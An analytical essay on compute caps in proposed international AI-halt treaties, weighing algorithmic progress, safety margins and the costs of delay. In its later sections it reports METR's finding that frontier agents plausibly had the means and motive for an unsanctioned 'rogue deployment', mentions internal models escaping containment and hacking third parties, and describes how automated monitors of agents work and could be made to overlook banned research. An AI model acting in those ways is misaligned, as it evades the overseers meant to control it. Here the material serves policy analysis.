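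The remaining factor of about 14 needs another reason. Progress could turn out much faster than threefold a year, as MIRI's researchers suspect, or the cap might have to last a long time without revision. Governments might also fear delayed dangers from each additional strong model, or want a buffer against cheating. These are respectable reasons, but they rest on separate claims that negotiators could check. Uncertainty about the danger point alone gives negotiators no way to decide when to raise the cap, whereas evidence on these claims could. For example, if inspectors showed that research limits were holding, the allowance for better algorithms could shrink and the cap could rise.

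### Precaution and very large losses

The illustrative example can produce very low caps because, at the extreme lower end of its bell curve, a small chance of a huge loss seems to justify any restriction at all. The curve was chosen for convenience, and no evidence supports it. Before any large runs, if ten times more compute were worth 0.1 percent of the loss from a catastrophe, the best cap would be about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, too low to require even a report under MIRI's draft. If it were worth 0.001 percent, the best cap would be around 10^19 FLOP, and by Aguirre's figure training AlphaFold would have been illegal.

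Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomically large reward in return for the victim's wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Multiplying probabilities by stakes without any further test can justify any demand in this way, including a ban on almost all computing.

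Past training runs can limit how low a cap this uncertainty justifies. If a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP was harmless, algorithms are fixed, and dangers appear at once, then the risk at 10^24 FLOP is zero, and so is the expected loss, however large the possible loss. A large possible loss can then justify a cap at the largest run so far, but not a lower one. Justifying a lower cap this way requires evidence that existing levels of compute may still be dangerous.

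Climate policy models also support only limited precaution. Lemoine's *Optimal Policy in a Tipping Climate* simulates a policymaker who faces possible tipping points at unknown temperatures and learns about them along the way. Allowing for these tipping points lowers the optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C, which is a substantial tightening but far short of ending all emissions. The result depends on how bad the tipping points are, and few climate models include anything as bad as extinction, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who accepts MIRI's view of the stakes.

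The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for decisions where the danger is uncertain. In an earlier version of their paper, Guillouet and Martimort (2024) state it as a duty to act cautiously unless the consequences of an act are known. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. Taken literally, these versions would forbid both building AI and restricting it.

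The objection has force here, since a global cap could itself contribute to a disaster. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists several ways this could happen: international restraint tends to concentrate power, it could give ground to authoritarian states, and progress could build up during a pause and then hit an unprepared society all at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of harmful political lock-in under a halt as medium, and the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low. If permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad as extinction, a cap that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raised the risk of tyranny by two would do more harm than good.

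Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, defended a narrower version in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). In his version, people should avoid the worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face alternatives whose outcomes could be unacceptable. The threats must also be realistic. A ban on runs far above the frontier meets these conditions fairly well if one takes the experts' 10 percent seriously, though people who hope that AI will cure their diseases care a great deal about the gains. A ban on new 10^24 FLOP runs meets them less well. Runs hundreds of times larger haven't led to extinction, so it's hard to see a realistic way for a run of this size to do so with existing methods.

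Despite these dangers, Carlsmith thinks the case for "building the brakes", or developing the ability to restrain AI if evidence shows it is necessary, is quite strong. Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might need it to survive, and Carlsmith summarizes their position in that case as "our plan is to die". This is a good argument against rejecting every limit in advance. But the ability to restrain AI is useful wherever the cap is set, so someone could accept Carlsmith's whole case and still prefer a cap of 10^26 FLOP to one of 10^24.

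## How large is the safety margin, and how long does it last?

Better algorithms are the soundest reason for setting a cap below the largest run so far. How far below depends on how fast algorithms improve and how long the cap has to hold:

cap ≤ S / g^T

- S is the training compute that has proved safe with the methods in use when the clock starts.
- g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.
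- T is the number of years the cap must last without revision.

After one year, S/g operations are enough to reach the capability that took S operations at the start, and after two years, S/g² are enough. If the cap in year T is higher than S/g^T, a developer can legally train a model more capable than any that experience has shown to be safe. The safety margin is the ratio of S to the cap.

Suppose that training with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, is safe. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP then has a 500-fold safety margin. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, that margin lasts about 5.7 years. If it falls tenfold a year, the margin lasts about 2.7 years. Starting from the roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP reported for GPT-6 Astra would add six months in the first case and three in the second.

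The plans need much longer than that. ControlAI wants at least 20 years, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt may have to last decades, since even five years might not be enough to solve alignment. For a margin of 500 to last 20 years, g could be no higher than about 1.36, which means the compute requirement could fall by at most about 27 percent a year.

The factor of 500 is probably too generous as well, because Grok 4 used a lot of compute for what it could do. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, which puts the requirement nearer 10^26 FLOP. A cap has to hold against the most efficient developer, so the margin was already nearer 100. That lasts 4.2 years at threefold annual progress and two years at tenfold. *Is there "Secret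 Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds much larger differences between developers, with the compute required for a given capability varying by up to a factor of 61.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

MIRI's threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, halving about every eight months. The 95 percent interval for that factor is wide, from 1.5 to 64 on updated data. The method also assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. On the other hand, the estimate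 leaves out post-training, which has contributed much of the progress since 2023.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, studied more recent models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but results for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Scher expects a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

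One critic suspected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, had produced these high numbers. When Scher left those models out, the average fell only to 44 and the median didn't change. The critic conceded the point but objected that newer models may have been tuned to the benchmarks and that reasoning models get part of their score from extra inference compute. Even so, the critic thought threefold was too low and forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year on Scher's measure.

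Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. The formula uses this measure, but it makes the margin look shorter-lived than it is, because developers often catch up by distilling a large model into a small one. Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give access to higher ones. If distillation accounts for most of a 20-fold fall in the compute needed, developers working under the cap might soon match the best existing model, which experience suggests is safe, and then improve on it much more slowly.

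After reviewing the published estimates, Ho puts progress at about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, but says this guess could change from one day to the next. Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. The source of the progress doesn't affect the formula, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to stop it by restricting research.

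### Why falling prices are a poor guide

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree on roughly three- to fourfold a year: the eight-month halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and a study of prices. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the price study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), instead tracks the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score. That cost falls five- to tenfold a year. The study then considers only open models, to remove the effect of competition, and divides out cheaper hardware, which leaves about threefold for better algorithms.

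Cheaper hardware does not reduce the safety margin, because it does not make models trained at the cap more capable. But more people could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have more potential violators to watch. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year, so a run that cost a million dollars would cost about $450,000 two years later.

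Even the remaining threefold figure is for inference efficiency. A developer can make a model that takes less compute to run by training a small one for longer, which may save no training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools one estimate of inference efficiency with three of training efficiency and gets about 2.5-fold a year. That suits a study of how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, but for a cap on training, g should measure training efficiency alone.

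### Would a cap slow progress by itself?

All these estimates come from years when training compute was growing quickly, and some of the measured progress may depend on that growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. They found that those improvements explained less than a factor of 10, and estimated that others in the literature explained less than another factor of 10.

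Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer. To reach one level of performance, the LSTM in the experiments needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. The measured gain from this single invention therefore kept rising as training runs grew.

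If progress works this way, capabilities would eventually stagnate once compute stopped growing, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. A cap would also hinder research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test.

A gain of less than 100-fold in 11 years is at most about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a margin of 500 would last almost 15 years. That is too optimistic for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP. According to Ho, extrapolating the results to 10^23 FLOP gives about 2.2-fold a year, and the results don't include most gains from better data and post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking there. Under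 a cap, they would look for methods that work below it.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | How long a margin of 500 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Algorithms, 2012–2023 | At most about 1.5-fold | About 15 years or more |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | Algorithms, 2012–2023 | 2.2-fold | 7.7 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 5.7 years |
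| Epoch AI (Ho) | All training, early 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2.7 years (9.0 to 1.6) |
| Scher | Catch-up, expectation for 2026 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.1 years (9.0 to 1.2) |

Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research. Tadepalli simulates AI research with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, and progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't a probability, and the model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a cap would partly create. Still, a constant g over 20 years is a strong assumption for a treaty to rely on. Without limits on research, negotiators could plan on a cap of 10^24 FLOP holding for about three years, and six years would be optimistic.

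### Research limits and the level of the cap

This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as compute. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government that refuses inspections can later accept them, but nobody can make researchers forget a better training method, so a treaty can't recover any margin lost before it takes effect.

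If research limits worked perfectly, g would be 1 from the day the treaty took effect, and the cap would only have to allow for progress before then. Suppose the treaty takes two years to arrive, as MIRI's researchers imagined. A cap of 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP would then be low enough if progress were threefold a year, and 5 × 10^24 if it were tenfold. The table shows how long a cap of 10^24 would last after those two years if the limits worked less well. Progress is measured in orders of magnitude, so limits that stop half of a tenfold yearly gain leave a gain of about 3.2-fold.

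| Share of progress the limits stop | If g would otherwise be 3 | If g would otherwise be 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 years | 0.7 years |
| Half | 7.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 90 percent | 37 years | 7 years |
| All | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

With threefold progress, fairly good research limits and a cap of 10^24 could last for decades. With tenfold progress, even research limits that stopped 90 percent of it would fail after seven years. Small improvements matter too, because the draft restricts only research expected to produce large ones. Legal gains of 20 percent a year would compound to a factor of 38 over 20 years.

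Combining a low cap with research limits could count the same risk twice, since both are partly meant to deal with better algorithms. The low cap could serve as insurance in case some research evades the limits, but MIRI's draft already includes another safeguard. Developers may use only approved methods above 10^22 FLOP, so someone with a forbidden method would have to use it in a smaller run or hide the run. The margin between 5 × 10^26 and 10^22 FLOP is a factor of 50,000. Even if research continued freely, that margin would last 9.8 years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 4.7 years if they improved tenfold. If inspectors can recognise new methods, also banning 10^25 FLOP runs that use approved methods adds little protection against research that evades the limits.

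Inspectors may well miss some of them, though. A quietly improved dataset is much harder to notice than a new architecture, and Ho suspects that data account for most of the gains. Some insurance is therefore reasonable, but how much depends on g. With two years' delay and perfect research limits, a cap of 10^24 would be 56 times lower than necessary at threefold progress and only five times lower at tenfold. A factor of five is modest insurance against leaks, but leaks alone can hardly justify a factor of 56.

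The two safeguards could also fail together. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. Progress would then speed up just as governments lost the means to restrain it, so no plausible margin would last long.

### How each plan lets the cap move

Because nobody knows g well, the procedure for changing a cap may matter more than its starting level. In MIRI's draft, the Coalition Technical Body proposes new thresholds, and the United States and China can each veto them. The body's director can make an urgent change alone if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it.

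The draft makes the cap hard to move in either direction. The emergency power favours lowering it, since it is hard to imagine a security emergency that calls for a higher cap, but a lasting cut needs the consent of both countries, just as an increase does. A cap that nobody changes also becomes looser as algorithms improve. If progress is tenfold a year, a deadlocked council would in effect raise the cap tenfold every year. If the research limits hold, deadlock would instead keep AI where it is, even after the evidence for a low cap has weakened.

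The evidence the technical body would collect could more easily justify lowering the cap than raising it. Scher and colleagues want it to test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly to detect algorithmic progress made despite the research ban. A surprisingly capable model trained with 10^23 FLOP would be a good reason to lower the cap. An unimpressive one would confirm that 10^23 is safe but provide little evidence about 10^25. The case for raising the cap would have to rest on other evidence, such as years of experience with the larger models that already exist. The technical body can also exempt safety evaluations from the cap, so it could authorise a supervised run at 10^25 FLOP to test whether that level is safe.

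Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending the halt altogether: a field of alignment research with years of success behind it, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. These conditions are sensible before anyone builds a superintelligence but far too demanding for a modest increase in the cap, and the draft gives no easier standard for that. An official who wanted to allow 10^25 FLOP while alignment remained unsolved would have only the general power to revise thresholds, with no guidance on when to use it.

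Aguirre's Keep the Future Human deliberately sets different conditions for lowering and raising the compute limit. The international agency may lower it if necessary to compensate for better algorithms, and may raise it if that is safe and advisable, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". Nobody can give such guarantees for a large general model today, so the worry is justified for this plan.

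The power to lower the cap is also more important in Aguirre's plan than in MIRI's. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP has no safety margin because it is slightly above the largest reported run, and the plan has no general limits on research. To hold capabilities constant, the agency would have to lower the cap to MIRI's 10^24 within three years if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, or in a little over six years if it improves threefold.

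ControlAI's plan partly adjusts to algorithmic progress, because its test against human remote workers would catch a capable model however efficient its algorithm. But regulators would still need to lower the compute limit to prevent such a model from being trained. Miotti's 2023 treaty provided for this through yearly reviews. Like MIRI's draft, it also set a demanding condition for ending the halt.

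Lowering a cap may be harder than these texts suggest. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power and societies to come to depend on AI, and both would make restrictions harder to tighten. Each cut to Aguirre's cap would outlaw runs that companies had carried out legally the year before. Governments would have to overcome opposition to these cuts every year, whereas under MIRI's plan they would have to overcome much stronger opposition at the start. The difficulty of lowering a cap later is a better argument for starting low than uncertainty about the danger point, but only if the limits on research are effective. If prohibited research continues anyway, governments would have to lower MIRI's cap too.

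Negotiators could try to avoid these fights by writing the formula into the treaty, so that the cap fell automatically if measured progress showed that research limits weren't holding, and otherwise stayed the same. But they would first have to agree on how to measure g. Across Ho's range of 2 to 50, the correct cap after one year could differ by a factor of 25.

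## What does a low cap prevent once stronger models already exist?

Even a cap that fell in step with better algorithms would apply only to new training runs, not to existing models, some of which are probably far stronger than anything a developer could train with 10^24 FLOP today. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that model's training compute at around 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap. The estimate is speculative, but MIRI's draft would let people keep using the model whatever the true figure is.

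### Why the draft leaves old models in use

Scher and colleagues accept this mainly because no government can recall weights that developers have already published. That reason covers only open models, and the strongest models are closed. Those run on servers that a few companies control, and a government could order the companies to switch them off. The draft spares closed models too because Scher and colleagues want to preserve the use of AI that they consider safe. They admit that they may not have struck the best balance between benefits and drawbacks.

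The draft restricts improvements to existing models. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP however the developer describes the run.

The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training is easier to break in secret than the main cap of 10^24. At the speed MIRI assumes, sixteen unmonitored H100s would take two years to reach the main cap but only 73 days to reach the post-training limit. The limit also prevents less as methods improve. The post-training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If post-training becomes three times more efficient each year, the same improvement would fit under the limit after about 21 months, or after about 10 months if efficiency grows tenfold a year. R1 came out in January 2025, so a developer using today's methods could perhaps repeat that step legally, if the technical body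 had approved those methods.

Some improvements need no training. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so people could keep building better tools and instructions around an old model. Such changes raised GLM-5.1's score on programming tasks by 13 percentage points. A strong old model can also write training data for a small new one, which the draft seems not to count.

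This is tolerable if the old models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", as MIRI believed in 2025. By the researchers' reasoning, once a model could cause catastrophic harm in use or substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures than the draft contains. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that delay could change this.

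### Can existing models automate AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

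AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing code to serve models. In an earlier post with the same title (2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

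Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude didn't do any of the measured work with full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, then had one Claude model investigate how staff and AI carried them out and another grade the degree of automation. The 26 percent is uncertain because a Claude model graded Claude's contribution, but the rise since February is probably too large for generous grading to explain.

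For a treaty, the share of tasks matters less than whether research goes faster as a result. METR investigated this at Anthropic, with access to confidential evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The report adds that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

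Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works back from that doubling to how much AI must be helping. Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If methods alone account for the doubling, researchers must be finding improvements perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes labour and experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

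rate of improvement ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stayed on its old trend, research labour would then have to be four to nine times more productive. Cotra settles on about ten times, because easy improvements also run out sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours as the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. That is 133 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). Naam had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead.

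Both findings could be right. An agent that fails at one 12-minute task in five can still speed up a researcher who checks its work and runs many copies at once. Naam's figures are good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme alone, but much weaker evidence on whether it can double the speed of one that people run. Scher and colleagues wrote "substantially automate", not "fully", and on an ordinary reading Anthropic's models now meet that condition or come very close.

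### Can existing models do catastrophic harm?

The evidence here is more mixed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

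AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, criminals with a copy of such a model without safeguards could do great damage. But most of that damage would be recoverable, unlike the loss of control that the treaty is meant to prevent.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which bears more directly on loss of control, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. It concluded, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, refers to recent cases in which internal models escaped containment and hacked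 third parties. These cases were not catastrophes, and a minimal rogue deployment is a long way from one that nobody can shut down. But this evidence makes it harder than it was in 2025 to say with confidence that existing models are not yet dangerous.

### What the cap would still stop

If existing models can do much of AI research, a cap on training may come too late unless governments also limit how people use those models. This would happen only if the models kept finding better methods after the treaty removed most of the compute for experiments. METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but it studied a company with enormous amounts of compute.

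Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose AI makes research labour ten times more productive. If the treaty cut compute for experiments tenfold, methods would improve as fast as they did before AI helped. If it cut compute a hundredfold, they would improve at about a third of that speed. A secret group with sixteen chips would have far less than a hundredth of a leading company's compute. So the cap comes too late only if AI can replace experiments with thought to a degree that the formula doesn't allow, if AI makes labour much more than ten times as productive, or if many experiments get around the limits.

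The cap would also still block the next step in capability if that step requires a new training run. The cyber results suggest that it often does. OpenAI trained stronger models that succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and the improvement didn't come from testers finding a better way to use Sol. A government that had stopped training after Sol would probably have prevented that advance, at least for a while.

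A cap of 10^26 FLOP would let developers keep training models of familiar size with steadily better methods, while a cap of 10^24 would stop them. This is a better argument for a low cap than the uncertainty about where the danger begins. The advantage lasts only while 10^24 FLOP is too little to match existing models, which could be a short time if methods become ten times more efficient each year.

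Someone could also conclude from the same two years that the cap is too low, because developers have trained many models with more than 10^24 FLOP and none has caused a catastrophe. This inference holds only if the dangers would appear promptly and the models are harmless in themselves, not because somebody is guarding them.

The second requirement separates open models from closed ones. Many models above 10^24 FLOP have public weights, so anyone can strip their safeguards. Their record is good evidence that a few times 10^24 FLOP was safe with the methods of 2025. The record of the largest closed models is weaker evidence, because companies run them behind filters and monitors, and AISI's tests show how much the models can do without such protection. If a treaty allowed new runs of 10^26 FLOP because of that record, it should also require developers to keep the weights secret and the safeguards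 on.

Existing models could well be too weak to cause a catastrophe but too good at research to leave unregulated. In that case, changing the training cap wouldn't solve the problem, and governments would need rules on how those models are used.

### What limits on use would involve

MIRI's draft already requires inspectors to tell whether chips are training a new AI or running an old one. To limit research use, they would also have to know what the AI was working on. A request to speed up training code might come from a hospital training a model to read X-rays or from a company trying to build a better general model, and the code could look much the same.

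Treaty inspectors would have to rely on automatic monitors, as Anthropic does, because AI agents do too much work for people to check it all. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and its automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second monitor, which reviews finished work, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Inspectors would also have to trust that whoever ran the monitors hadn't trained them to overlook forbidden research.

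Inspection is most feasible at the leading companies. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, with access to digital records and the right to question employees. It argues that governments could use this access to prevent an intelligence explosion. Heavy use of AI for research also shows up in a company's accounts. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. But METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that if the host can redact the best evidence, an inspector may learn a great deal and still be unable to reassure anyone else. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance on what inspectors could tell the other side.

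Governments could limit how much inference is run, as Aguirre proposes with his cap on operations per second, or limit AI companies' research compute. Neither would require reading anyone's work. They could also withdraw the strongest closed models, or allow them only for approved purposes. Such rules are easier to check, but they would also restrict harmless uses. Withdrawing models would remove the draft's largest concession to the public.

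None of this would do much about open models. The draft lets anyone keep sixteen H100s unmonitored, a limit chosen with training in mind. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. At seven tokens a second, Aguirre's figure for the speed of human thought, one copy uses about 5 × 10^11 operations a second. Sixteen H100s could run about 3,000 copies at only 5 percent of their full 8-bit speed, which allows for time spent waiting on memory. V3 is too weak for this to be alarming, but the same chips could run a stronger open model of the same size from 2026 or 2027.

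Governments would have to lower the chip limit a long way to control the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision, but that would only halve the number of copies that could run. Controls built into the chips might eventually let inspectors restrict particular uses remotely, but the researchers expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop and another year or two to fit to existing chips. Smaller models already run on home computers, which the researchers think it would be wrong to monitor.

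Limits on use would extend a rule for organisations that train large models to people who only run them. The narrowest version would forbid existing models from doing AI research in declared data centres and allow all other uses. Governments could probably enforce that for a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2, but they couldn't enforce it for a model whose weights were already public and that ran on sixteen chips or fewer.

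## Could a looser limit prevent superintelligence at lower cost?

MIRI's plan already rules out most new general models of today's quality, and limits on how people use existing models would make it more burdensome. In 2026 several groups instead proposed "pacing" AI, in which governments or companies would slow development without stopping it. Leicht (2026) prefers this to a pause in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, because halting AI and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder.

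Many pacing plans would delay superintelligence too, some of them by years. The extra cost of a low cap is therefore mainly the better AI, short of superintelligence, that a looser limit would allow. Whether that cost is worth paying depends on what the cap protects against that the alternatives don't. Superintelligence could arrive by at least four routes:

- A company that follows the rules trains a larger model than anyone has before.
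- Such a company trains a model of familiar size with much better methods, perhaps found by AI.
- A secret project uses hidden chips.
- The agreement collapses and the race resumes.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP closes the first route. It closes the second for a few years, or longer if limits on research hold. It removes the legal large runs among which a developer could hide an illegal one, but it doesn't make hidden chips easier to find. People disagree about how well it would prepare the world for a collapse.

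### What a low cap would give up

Under MIRI's draft, people would keep existing models, and exemptions would protect many specialised systems. But people would lose future general models and whatever they might have built on them. The think tank IFP lists faster economic growth, new technologies and novel cures among the possible benefits of more advanced AI. There are few published estimates of how much of this depends on models better than today's.

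The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because most organisations have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in a podcast interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI frozen at today's level would still bring change on the scale of the internet over 20 years.

A halt would also free chips for customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which an AI company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 percent on serving customers. If all the research compute went to customers, they would have more than four times as much as before. But this gain would happen only once, whereas without a halt customers would have kept getting better models every few months. Investors would lose as well, since many of them paid for chips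 expecting ever larger training runs.

The loss that matters most for safety is research on stronger systems. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older essay, points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI to study and spent their time on theory and toy experiments. A halt today would leave them better off than they were then, because they could study existing models for years. But they would need an exemption from the cap to test whether a new training method produces a safer large model, and either the United States or China could refuse it.

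### How long a delay is worth

Carlsmith's March 2026 essay weighs the price of delay itself. (Carlsmith's employer, Anthropic, is one of the companies that a low cap would hurt.) The essay discusses an argument by Nick Bostrom that even people who fear superintelligence should want only a short delay, because people die every year whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. In its simplest form, waiting another year is worthwhile if

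(1 − d) × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

- p₀ is the probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if someone builds it now.
- p₁ is the same probability after a year of safety research.
- d is the yearly risk of death from other causes, which safe superintelligence is assumed to end.

Bostrom puts d at 2.5 percent for people alive today. Carlsmith thinks that is too high and uses 0.75 percent, based on about 60 million deaths a year among eight billion people. For someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, d is instead the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith puts at 0.1 percent.

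| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk (d) | Fall in AI risk that justifies one more year, starting from 20% | Starting AI risk above which a 20-year halt pays, if it removes that risk entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 2.1 points | 40% |
| People alive today (Carlsmith) | 0.75% | 0.6 points | 14% |
| Civilisation (Carlsmith) | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 2% |

A few years of delay look easy to justify on most of these numbers, as Carlsmith concludes. Twenty years are harder. If the risk is 10 percent, the figure MIRI's researchers cite, a halt that long would cost people alive today more than it gained them, even at Carlsmith's lower death rate. It would still be clearly worthwhile for civilisation. The case for halting for decades therefore depends on caring about future generations or on thinking the risk well above 10 percent. (Yudkowsky and Soares think it is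 far above.)

Carlsmith also objects to demanding formal proof, or something near it, before lifting restrictions. Once other dangers accumulate faster than delay reduces the danger from AI, waiting does harm even if AI still poses some danger.

### Freezing the frontier

The simplest looser limit would cap training compute at the size of the largest run so far, about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. It would stop larger declared runs as surely as MIRI's cap does. It would do very little to limit progress from better methods, because Anthropic has already advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP.

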